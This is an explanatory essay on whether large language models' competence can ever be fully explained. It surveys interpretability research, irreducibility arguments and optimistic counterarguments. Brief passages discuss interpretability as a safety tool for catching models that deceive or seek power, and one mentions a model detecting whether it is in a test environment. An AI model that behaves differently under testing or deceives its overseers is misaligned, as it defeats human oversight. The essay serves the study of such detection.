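# Whether part of an AI model's competence cannot be explained, and what that means for safety

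## What it means to explain a model's competence

An AI model's competence is what it can reliably do, as distinct from what it aims at. Large models now write working software and prove new theorems, and nobody can fully explain how, not even the companies that built them. Some researchers think part of this competence can never be explained. Others think everything a model can do has an explanation, and that finding it only takes work and better tools. The disagreement matters for safety because people who cannot explain a system have to judge it by what it has done so far. It is also partly about words, since "explain" can mean several things here and "inexplicable" has at least four meanings.

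### Training, weights and activations

A large language model is an artificial neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that takes in text as numbers and returns a probability for each possible next word. Its output depends on its weights (or parameters), the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Nobody picks these values. People "specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it. In the process described in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, developers start with random weights and give the network a vast body of text and the single task of predicting the next word. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely, and this is repeated trillions of times.

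The weights are fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from its weights and each new prompt.

In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model for download (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The model has a trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active at a time (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Anyone with enough hardware could follow every multiplication between a question and its answer. That record would specify the model's behaviour exactly, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers do not regard having it as understanding the network.

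In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small network to add two numbers and subtract 113 if the total reached 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer almost perfectly. They could see all of its weights, a little over 200,000, but reading them one by one would not have revealed how it got its answers.

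The researchers found that the network adds by rotating. It turns each number *a* into an angle, *a* × *k*/113 of a full turn for some whole number *k*, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then uses standard trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine for *a* + *b*. For every candidate answer *c*, it computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is highest, at 1, when *c* is correct. One value of *k* is not enough, because a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. With *k* = 14, for example, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 when the right answer is 37. The network therefore uses five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

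Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening. Deleting the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. The arithmetic had been available from the start, but they had to discover a description that made sense of it and lets a person work out what the network will do with a pair that nobody has tried. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such knowledge in the weights and activations.

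### Four senses of "inexplicable"

Someone who calls a competence inexplicable may mean any of these:

1. The possessor cannot state how it does the task.
2. An account exists, but it is too long for a person to hold.
3. No description of the system is shorter than the system itself.
4. No description exists in concepts that humans have.

A system can easily fit the first description and none of the others. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that determines its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This explanation was wrong, but the researchers found a better one by tracing the model's computation.

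An explanation can also be too long to follow, though how long is too long depends on the reader. The same Anthropic team needed a few hours of human effort to understand what their method found on prompts of a few dozen words, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation. Better tools would reduce that effort. No single engineer understands the whole design of an airliner, but someone understands each part, and a long explanation of a model might be divided in the same way.

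Whether a shorter description exists is a mathematical question, easily confused with whether a person can hold that description in mind. Kolmogorov complexity makes the mathematical question precise by measuring the length of the shortest program that produces the thing described. A random telephone number very likely has no description shorter than itself, yet anyone can memorize it. A trillion weights might shrink a thousandfold and still leave a billion numbers, more than anyone could read. The clock-arithmetic network shrinks very well. A paragraph of trigonometry can replace its 200,000 weights as an account of what the network does, though it doesn't give the exact value of each weight.

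The claim about missing concepts comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who assume that machines divide the world into different concepts than people do. Their example is the 37th move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players, and any general pattern behind it is still unknown. But people can learn new concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge. They presented these to four top grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions of that kind. The researchers had looked for teachable concepts, so the result does not show that all machine concepts are teachable. Hewitt and colleagues allow that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept if the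 description can be long and cumbersome, in which case the problem of missing concepts is a problem of length.

Face recognition shows that a skill can be inexplicable in one sense but not in another. People know about 5,000 faces on average, according to an estimate cited in *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex*, but they can say next to nothing about how they tell them apart, so the skill is inexplicable in the first sense. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made faces a stock example of knowing more than one can tell for this reason. Neuroscientists study the brain instead of relying on people's accounts. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from face-selective cells in three macaques as the animals looked at more than a thousand human faces and about 1,400 other objects.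 The cells' initial response was suited to detecting a face. About 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, they switched, in less than 20 milliseconds, to a code suited to telling one face from another. The team could reconstruct recognisable versions of the faces on the screen from the activity of 486 cells.

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* summarises earlier work by Chang and Tsao, which found that cells that respond to faces encode a face's identity as a position along roughly 50 shared axes. A description of about fifty numbers is manageable, and some of the features the cells respond to, such as the distance between the eyes, are familiar. But Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, reject the claim that Chang and Tsao had "cracked the code" of individual face recognition,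 and how people encode all the faces they know remains largely unknown. This is a gap in the research, and nothing about it suggests that it must be permanent.

Calling a competence "irreducibly inexplicable" means that this kind of progress is impossible for it, whatever methods anyone develops. That claim needs its own argument, beyond the fact that no one has explained the competence yet. Philosophers similarly distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) puts virtually every system trained on large datasets in both classes. It reasonably attributes their opacity in practice to the number of weights and connections. It also argues that they are opaque in principle because they form their own models of the patterns in their data. That reason is not enough,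 since the clock-arithmetic network formed such a model too and Nanda and colleagues explained it.

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which builds on the work of the philosopher Paul Humphreys, argues from complexity instead, claiming that the functions between a deep network's layers are so nonlinear that no human can really interpret them. That claim is false as a statement about all networks, for the same reason. It may still be true of very large ones, and the serious arguments for irreducibility are about those.

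Some kinds of ignorance about a model can be reduced. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports the sociologist Jenna Burrell's analysis, which traced opacity to secrecy and technical illiteracy as well as to scale and complexity. Publishing the weights, as Mistral did, ends the secrecy but doesn't reduce the complexity. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls a separate puzzle, why training arrives at one solution and not another, learning opacity. This puzzle can remain unsolved even when the finished network is understood.

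### One output, one capability, the whole behaviour

An explanation also needs a specific question to answer. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish why a model made a particular decision from how it solves a whole class of problems. A further question is what the model will do in general.

Researchers usually explain a single output in terms of features, which are properties of the input or context that the network represents internally. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features in patterns across many neurons, often a direction in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues also require that changing a feature should change the behaviour that goes with it. Anthropic's researchers tested this by asking a model for the capital of the state where Dallas is. They found features for "Dallas is in Texas" leading to "the capital of Texas is Austin".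 When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This explains one answer, and it is good evidence that the model had not just memorised it.

An explanation of a capability has to cover many inputs. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a small model of computer code whose developers had forced most of its weights to zero. The model had to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The team isolated a circuit, a set of connected parts that does a particular job. Two neurons in an early layer detect and classify the opening mark, and an attention step in a later layer copies it forward. The circuit still worked after the team removed the rest of the model, and the model failed after they deleted the circuit's few connections. The team got only partial explanations for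 somewhat harder tasks.

The whole behaviour of a model is everything it would do on any input. The clock-arithmetic network has only one capability, so explaining that capability explains its whole behaviour. Nobody has explained the whole behaviour of a large language model, and combining smaller explanations may not be enough to do so. Quanta Magazine reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for slight variants of one task, and that when researchers switch off one part, other parts may take over its function. An explanation of how a model handles one prompt may therefore not hold for another. A person can consistently believe that each output of a large model has an explanation and that its behaviour as a whole has no usable one, but people arguing about this subject often shift from one claim to the other.

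### Behavioural and internal evidence

Behavioural, or black-box, evidence consists only of a model's inputs and outputs. It includes a model's description of its own reasoning, such as Claude's account of carrying the 1, because that description is also an output. Internal, or white-box, evidence comes from the model's weights and activations, and includes experiments that alter them, such as the swap of Texas for California.

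Models can behave identically while using different procedures. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined networks much like the one Nanda and colleagues had trained and found that many performed the same sums by a different procedure, which nobody would have guessed from the answers. Evidence from inside a network also has to be interpreted, and interpretations change. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both procedures are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

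How a network gets its answers matters only for cases that haven't been tested. Early in its training, the clock-arithmetic network answered all of its roughly 3,800 training pairs correctly, but it had only memorised them, and it did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data. An observer who saw only its answers to the training pairs couldn't have predicted how badly it would do on the others. Nanda and colleagues could find out by testing it on all the remaining pairs. No one can test a language model that thoroughly, because even with a vocabulary of just 50,000 words there are more than 10^93 possible prompts of twenty words.

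Deciding whether a model is safe to release means predicting how it will behave on prompts that no one has tried. Past successes support that prediction only if something connects the old cases to the new ones. The connection might be statistical, if the tests are a fair sample of later use, or it might be knowledge of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues think that safety most needs knowledge of the mechanism when a guarantee must extend beyond the tested range of inputs, or when someone has to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since a behavioural test can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. They also grant that finding a mechanism does not automatically bring control over the behaviour. Not every useful prediction requires a complete explanation. Someone who understands the quotation-mark circuit can predict with some confidence how that model will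 close a new string, while knowing almost nothing else about the model.

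## The argument that part of the competence cannot be explained

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers are unlikely ever to work out a large model circuit by circuit. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. People cannot account for many of their own decisions. A driver who picks one of two adjacent parking spots often can't say why, because too many small influences went into the choice.
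2. The most advanced AI models are now about as complex as human thought, so it is ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of their reasoning.
3. A useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to work with, ideally using only short-term memory. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a paragraph fills less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model, a far smaller model would probably have done the job.
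4. Shortening an account means losing the rare cases. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule gets right, and risks often arise in exactly those cases.
5. A complete mechanistic explanation is therefore probably out of reach, and an incomplete one is least reliable where safety depends on it most.

Hendrycks and Hiscott say only that a full explanation "may be intractable", not that it is impossible. They still want researchers to look inside models. They think researchers should study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing molecules. With this approach, called representation engineering, researchers can detect, strengthen or suppress a pattern without knowing which circuits produce it.

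The comparison with people is the weakest part of the case. The driver has trouble describing how they drive, but other people may still find a procedure that the person or model using it can't describe, as Anthropic's researchers did with how Claude adds numbers.

The point about size is better, but it leaves out everything between a paragraph and the whole file, which is about a billion times longer. A gigabyte of explanation would fill about a thousand long books, yet it would be only a thousandth of the size of a terabyte of weights. Nobody could hold it in mind, but people could look up the part they needed, as engineers do with an airliner's documentation. A much smaller system might also have been able to do the same job. For example, training gave the clock-arithmetic network 200,000 weights for a task that a programmer can write in one line of code.

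The argument is harder to answer for rare cases. If a model receives a billion prompts a day and researchers' description of it fails on one in a million, the description fails a thousand times a day, and nobody knows in advance on which prompts. Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has raised a similar worry, which Dean W. Ball quotes in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*. Olah says that most of a network's features may be so rare that researchers will never pick them out without a breakthrough, and he compares these features to dark matter.

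But a model doesn't always need an unusual mechanism to handle an unusual prompt. The clock-arithmetic network used the same five frequencies for pairs it had never seen as for the rest. Experiments are needed to determine how much a large model relies on general methods for strange inputs, and how much on stored exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott assume that exceptions play a large part, which is plausible for language, but they don't demonstrate it.

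People who make this argument also cite past failures to explain models. One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a particular kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when researchers tried another set of texts. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that performed one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the available explanations as partial and limited to processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities. This record is a good reason to expect slow progress, but it can't establish that no explanation exists.

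Hendrycks and Hiscott get some support from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in a 2018 interview that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". Hinton is inferring this from the long failure to write such rules by hand. That failure is convincing evidence against simple rules, but much weaker evidence against complicated ones, or against rules that someone might recover from a network that already recognises pedestrians.

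### Explaining how the network learned instead

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a reason to expect that simple rules will explain only part of a competence. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, and three rules are enough never to lose. Go has more than 10^(10^48) possible games, and nobody has found a compact way to judge how good a position is, although people have long tried to condense the game into books. A player who has mastered any small number of rules for Go still has much to gain from learning the rest.

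Lillicrap and Kording expect a system with broad, human-like abilities to be even harder to compress, because so much of what it knows is arbitrary. Their example is balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No one could derive these facts from a principle. People have this kind of knowledge about roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and they know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. Researchers have shrunk networks that classify photographs, but not easily below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and Lillicrap and Kording point out that people can't make sense of even the shrunken versions.

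Lillicrap and Kording therefore propose to explain a network by describing what produced it: the objective that training rewards, the learning rule that adjusts the weights, the architecture (how the parts connect) and the data. The first three fit into a few pages of code and equations. Nobody can describe the data compactly, but one can say where it came from. They count this as real understanding because people can act on it. Someone who knows how a network was made can change the process to build one for a new task, whereas someone who has only the finished weights can do little with them beyond the original task.

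The recipe explains why a network is competent at all, but it is much less useful for predicting what a particular network will do with a particular input, and safety decisions depend on such predictions. The clock-arithmetic network had the same recipe throughout its training, both while it was only memorising and after it had learned to add, so nobody could tell from the recipe alone which stage it had reached.

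The balloon argument also fails to distinguish what a system knows from how it uses that knowledge. A telephone directory can't be summarized, but anyone can explain how to look up a number in it. Similarly, the fact that Dallas is in Texas is arbitrary in the balloon argument's sense, but combining it with the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas is a procedure, which Anthropic's researchers were able to trace. It may therefore be possible to explain many of a model's procedures even if its stock of facts can't be summarized.

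Lillicrap and Kording say researchers may one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. Their test is that people should be able to use it to write a strong image recogniser or Go player directly, with no training. They also say that a meaningful understanding of such networks may be impossible, and suggest looking for a proof of this, or that it may be possible only for a superhuman intelligence.

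### Processes with no shortcut

Lillicrap and Kording worry about how long a description would be, while the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram worries about how much work it takes to find out what a system will do. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day until then. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it allows no such shortcut. Even someone who knows the rules perfectly must carry out a million steps to learn the state of such a process after a million steps.

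Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, applies this idea to trained systems, using toy models simple enough to draw. In one of them, a row of black and white cells changes step by step, and each cell at each step follows one of two fixed rules. The goal is a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. Wolfram's program switches the rule used at one random place at a time and keeps any change that doesn't make the result worse. It soon succeeds, but different runs give different solutions, and most of them look like a tangle that just happens to end at the right moment. A tidy solution uses the second rule only once, in the right place, but the random search normally misses it.

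Wolfram thinks neural networks are like this too, because training finds some complicated process that happens to give the right results rather than constructing a mechanism. He compares it to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The builder can explain the wall's particular pattern only by saying that those were the stones. On this view, developers could restrict training to processes that people can follow, but they would then give up most of the power that makes machine learning useful.

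These are toy systems, and Wolfram expects their behaviour to be irreducible but has not proved that it is. The clock-arithmetic network is a counterexample to any claim that training produces only mechanisms too tangled to explain, since its training arrived at textbook trigonometry. Wolfram's theory allows for such cases. In it, every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, where a simple law holds. For example, the molecules of a gas move in ways too complicated to follow, but its pressure and temperature obey short equations. Wolfram doubts that the pockets in a neural network will be about anything people care to know. Lillicrap and Kording are wary of comparing brains to gases, because gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry effects from an animal's whole life.

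In his 2022 essay *The limited upside of interpretability*, Peter S. Park used irreducibility to argue against interpretability as a safety plan. He argued that the most efficient way to predict a complex AI agent is generally to run it in the environment where it will act, and that studying its internal data will not provide a shortcut. Simplified models can give robust predictions, but only narrow ones. A reader replied that nobody can predict AlphaZero's individual moves without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether a model is still in a test environment, and see the model's behaviour change when they alter the result. Park agreed that such coarse knowledge was possible but remained "somewhat pessimistic" about getting it.

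The reader has the stronger argument, because irreducibility, where it holds, rules out a shortcut to predicting everything a system will do. Safety decisions mostly depend on a few broad questions, and we have to check separately whether each one has a shortcut.

### Cheng's proof

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further than any of these authors and offers a proof by contradiction about large language models (LLMs). Suppose someone has fully explained a language model. By Cheng's definition, they have a set of human-readable rules that completely describes the model's behaviour on every input. Such a set is equivalent to an expert system, the dominant kind of AI program in the 1980s, which engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But decades of experience have shown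 that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition. Cheng concludes that the explainable part of a model is what expert systems could already do, and that everything valuable about the model lies in the rest.

The argument uses "expert system" in two different senses. In the step from rules to expert systems, the term has to cover every possible set of readable rules, including sets that nobody has written, but in the appeal to history it covers only the programs that people actually built. Those programs fell short because specialists couldn't put enough of their knowledge into words, or because engineers couldn't write enough of it down. Neither limit applies to rules that researchers recover from a trained model by studying its weights, such as the clock-arithmetic network's method,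 which no one would have discovered by interviewing people who are good at arithmetic.

The program that runs a model is also a set of rules, and it has all of the model's abilities. Each line tells the computer to multiply two numbers or add up the results, and a person can read any line. So rules as such are not weaker than language models. A trillion such lines are not human-readable in any useful sense, as Cheng could reply, but that would make length the obstacle, and Cheng insists that it is not.

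Cheng argues that the obstacle is structural and uses the example of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. Ding's best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the force of the stroke and much else, and the best value of each depends on all the others. Cheng thinks that no number of if-then rules can capture variables that depend on one another continuously, because language, logic and even mathematical formulas are discrete. Any description in them loses something, as a mosaic copy of an oil painting does.

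But discrete symbols can describe continuous things exactly. The equation x² + y² = 1 describes every point on a circle, and the possible values of each variable depend on the other. Physicists use differential equations to describe whole systems of interdependent quantities. The competence also doesn't seem to depend on continuity. Wolfram found that a small neural network still worked after its weights had been rounded to a limited set of values, and that toy systems with no continuous quantities could learn. Cheng concedes that "in theory, human language can describe any phenomenon" if the manual is thick enough, and calls this impossible only in practice, which makes the obstacle one of length rather than structure.

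Even without these problems, the conclusion would not follow. If no set of rules covers everything a model does, something is left over, but it need not contain all the value. For example, OpenAI's researchers found the circuit that closes a quotation with the right mark, which is a small part of what makes a coding model useful. Cheng's argument supports only a more modest historical point, that the rules specialists could state were not enough and that language models have acquired much of what those rules left out.

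### Whether Gödel's theorem rules out self-explanation

Cheng argues that a model people can't explain could not explain itself either. Cheng bases this on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Cheng takes to show that a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself.

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are about what can be proved in a formal system, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. The first theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, is that any such system that is consistent and can do a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's proof relies on the system describing itself, so neither theorem rules out self-description. He assigned a number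 to every formula and every derivation, which turned "this is a proof of that" into a relation between numbers that the system can express and check. Ordinary programs can describe themselves too, and programmers have written some whose only output is their own complete code.

The theorem also probably does not apply to language models, since they make mistakes and contradict themselves. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that attempts to apply results like Gödel's to the way agents process software have failed, partly because they assume an infallible agent. Charlesworth offers a more careful theorem about determining whether a given program ever stops. Roughly, if an agent can correctly deduce certain facts about how reliably a piece of software solves such problems, it can also deduce that the software lacks the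 agent's own ability to solve them. No agent can lack its own ability, so no agent can make these deductions about itself. This is a narrow limit on self-knowledge, and it would not stop a model from correctly explaining how it adds two numbers.

Rice's theorem, another result about programs, seems closer to what Cheng needs, but it only rules out a general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioural property. People can still settle the question for particular programs, and a safety decision concerns a particular model.

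Cheng has two further arguments. The first is that if a larger system explained the model, someone would have to explain the larger system, and so on without end. The second is that people working with a model would be no better off, because neither can fully explain itself. Both arguments assume that an explainer has to be explained first. But a doctor can explain how a kidney works although nobody can fully explain the doctor's brain. People instead need a way to check the explanation, such as deleting the five frequencies and seeing whether the network fails.

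### Which sense of "inexplicable" each author needs

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument requires only that a full account be too long for a person to hold in mind. They begin with people who can't state their own reasons, but the argument would work without these examples. It would also work if the weights could be compressed, since even a much shorter account could be too long for a reader. Hinton's remark about pedestrians is also about length, since he denies only that the rules are simple.

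Lillicrap and Kording sometimes write as if no shorter description existed, at least of what a network has learned about the world. Their evidence supports a weaker claim. When researchers shrank networks, they did get shorter descriptions, but these were still too long and obscure for anyone to follow, so here too the argument depends mostly on length.

Wolfram's argument fits none of the four senses exactly. It is closest to the claim that no description is shorter than the system itself, but it concerns the number of computational steps rather than the length of the description. An irreducible process can still have a very short description. One of Wolfram's examples is a pattern that dies out after 40 steps, and the rule that generates it is a table of 27 entries.

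Cheng's argument requires the strongest sense of "cannot be explained", that no description exists in concepts humans have. A weaker sense would leave open that better tools and more patience could overcome the limit. The proof doesn't establish the strongest sense, and the thick manual that Cheng allows in theory would be a description in human concepts.

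## The argument that every competence has an explanation

Researchers who expect every competence to have an explanation point out that trained networks give correct answers on inputs they never saw in training. The clock-arithmetic network correctly answered nearly all of the roughly 8,900 pairs left out of its training, when guessing would have got about 79 right. It can't have memorized those answers, because they weren't in its training data. Something in the weights must produce them, and describing it would explain the competence.

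Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) generalise this argument in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use "structure" to mean compressibility. For example, a record of a pendulum's position could run to many pages, but an equation and a starting point reproduce all of it. The world is full of such regularities, so the training data contain them too, and a network handles new inputs only to the extent that it has learned them. Networks trained on randomised data can memorise the data but never learn to generalise, because the data have no regularities.

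The online essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* adds that a language model is hard to read mainly because of its subject matter. Any system that predicted human writing as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 would have to represent most of what people write about, so it would be hard to read no matter what it was made of. The essay compares the situation to that of an astronomer in 1600 who despairs of Tycho Brahe's huge tables of planetary positions, in which Kepler later found his laws.

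This is a good argument that an explanation exists, but it doesn't show how large the explanation is. A few short laws turned out to explain Brahe's tables, whereas human writing depends on all the arbitrary facts in Lillicrap and Kording's balloon argument. A network might also generalise using thousands of partial rules, each right most of the time, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that some models rely on "bags of faulty heuristics".

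### What the modular addition network proves

Nanda and colleagues' account of the clock-arithmetic network shows that people can fully explain a skill that training produced and nobody designed. It doesn't follow that other skills are like this one. Addition on a clock has an exact one-line rule, but nobody has such a rule for writing a good summary. Mathematicians had also known for centuries the trigonometric identities that the network uses, so the researchers could recognise them. The network did only one task, with so few possible inputs that the researchers could check their account against all of them. To show that explanation is usually possible, researchers would need to explain many larger and messier skills.

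### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the general claim that people can understand what such systems do. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, and the weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms cover only intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for later work to define.

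The idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch and has a parallel in computing. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can run, given enough time and memory. Perhaps people can likewise follow any reasoning of a comparable kind if they have enough time, good explanations and tools to make up for their limited memory. The idea would fail if models depended heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which people could not understand even with unlimited translation and teaching.

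They also set out what would count as a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability. It has to meet four conditions:

- It is about the network itself, rather than the larger software system that may surround it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, rather than to convenient fictions.
- It follows the causes step by step from input to output, with no gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

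An explanation that meets these conditions can still be more or less faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure faithfulness by how closely the explanation's intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. Claude's explanation that it carries the 1 fails this test because it reaches the same answer as the model through steps that don't match the activations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form of the principle is true, but they don't argue that the principle is true. They concede that no general method could find the best explanation of every model for every purpose, because a good explanation depends on what its readers already know and what they want to do with it. They also warn that explaining a network may not explain a larger system built around it, just as studying one bird may reveal little about a flock.

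The parallel with computers shows less than it seems to. A person doing one multiplication a second could do a trillion in about 32,000 years and still not understand the model. The principle is useful only if the explanations are short enough for people to use, which is the point in dispute. It is a reasonable working assumption for someone starting to look for explanations, but the field's need for it is not evidence that it is true.

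### Amodei's race

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats the opacity of AI models as an engineering problem with a deadline. His April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* argues that many of the risks of AI come from this opacity. He wrote that developers who can only question a model can't rule out that it will deceive them, much as nobody can reliably identify terrorists by asking people whether they are one.

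Amodei based his optimism on recent progress. Researchers had learned to use sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and had begun to trace how features combine into circuits. Amodei also described an exercise in which one team hid a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. He admitted that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, and that researchers had found only a few of the millions of circuits he expected to exist.

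Amodei wanted a "brain scan" that would probably catch a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, and he gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems this way by 2027. He worried that even this might be too late, because he thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Such a scan requires much less than the strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism, just as doctors can find tumours with an MRI scanner without being able to explain the whole body.

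The field was still far from such a scan in 2026. Paul Christiano, who returned that year to lead the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that when a model fails, nobody can tell from its activations that something has gone wrong. Researchers also cannot predict how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 will solve a given type of mathematics problem from an analysis of how the model works, so they have to run it and count. Some researchers have given up on full understanding for now. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends that goal but grants that others have "pivoted towards more pragmatic approaches".

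### Outrageous coincidences

Christiano nevertheless thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. His reason comes from mathematics. Nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in π, but mathematicians believe it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits, they would expect a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason. A trained language model also looks like an outrageous coincidence, because a network with random weights would almost never predict text so well.

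The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this intuition into a conjecture that someone could in principle refute. It concerns reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that never turn two different inputs into the same output. A circuit that reads 30 bits and returns 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. This would happen about a thousand times on average, and the chance of it never happening would be about 1 in 10^445.

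Yet it never happens in some circuits, and in simple cases the reason is easy to see. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. The Center conjectures that every circuit with this property has such a reason, though perhaps a much more complicated one. More exactly, an efficient checking program should accept every circuit with the property when given a fairly short hint, but reject 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. If the program were not allowed to accept any circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

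Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the Center says a refutation might cause it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable and to change direction. A proof would not settle the matter for language models, because it would show that a hint exists for each circuit without showing how to find it.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations, which are looser than proofs. A proof about a network has to allow for every way its parts might interact, including accidental ones, and for a large network the guarantee would be too weak to use. In a heuristic explanation, researchers assume that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection, just as people estimate that a tenth of π's digits are zeros. New evidence can overturn the explanation. On one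 small trained network, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees other researchers had proved.

The Center compares such explanations by adding two amounts of surprise, both measured in bits. One is the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning how many things in it just happen to work out. The other is how surprising the behaviour remains to someone who knows the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

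The Center's example is a random-looking circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The circuit's last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Knowing this lowers the surprise of each TRUE to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes one bit, since it could have been an AND.

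| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

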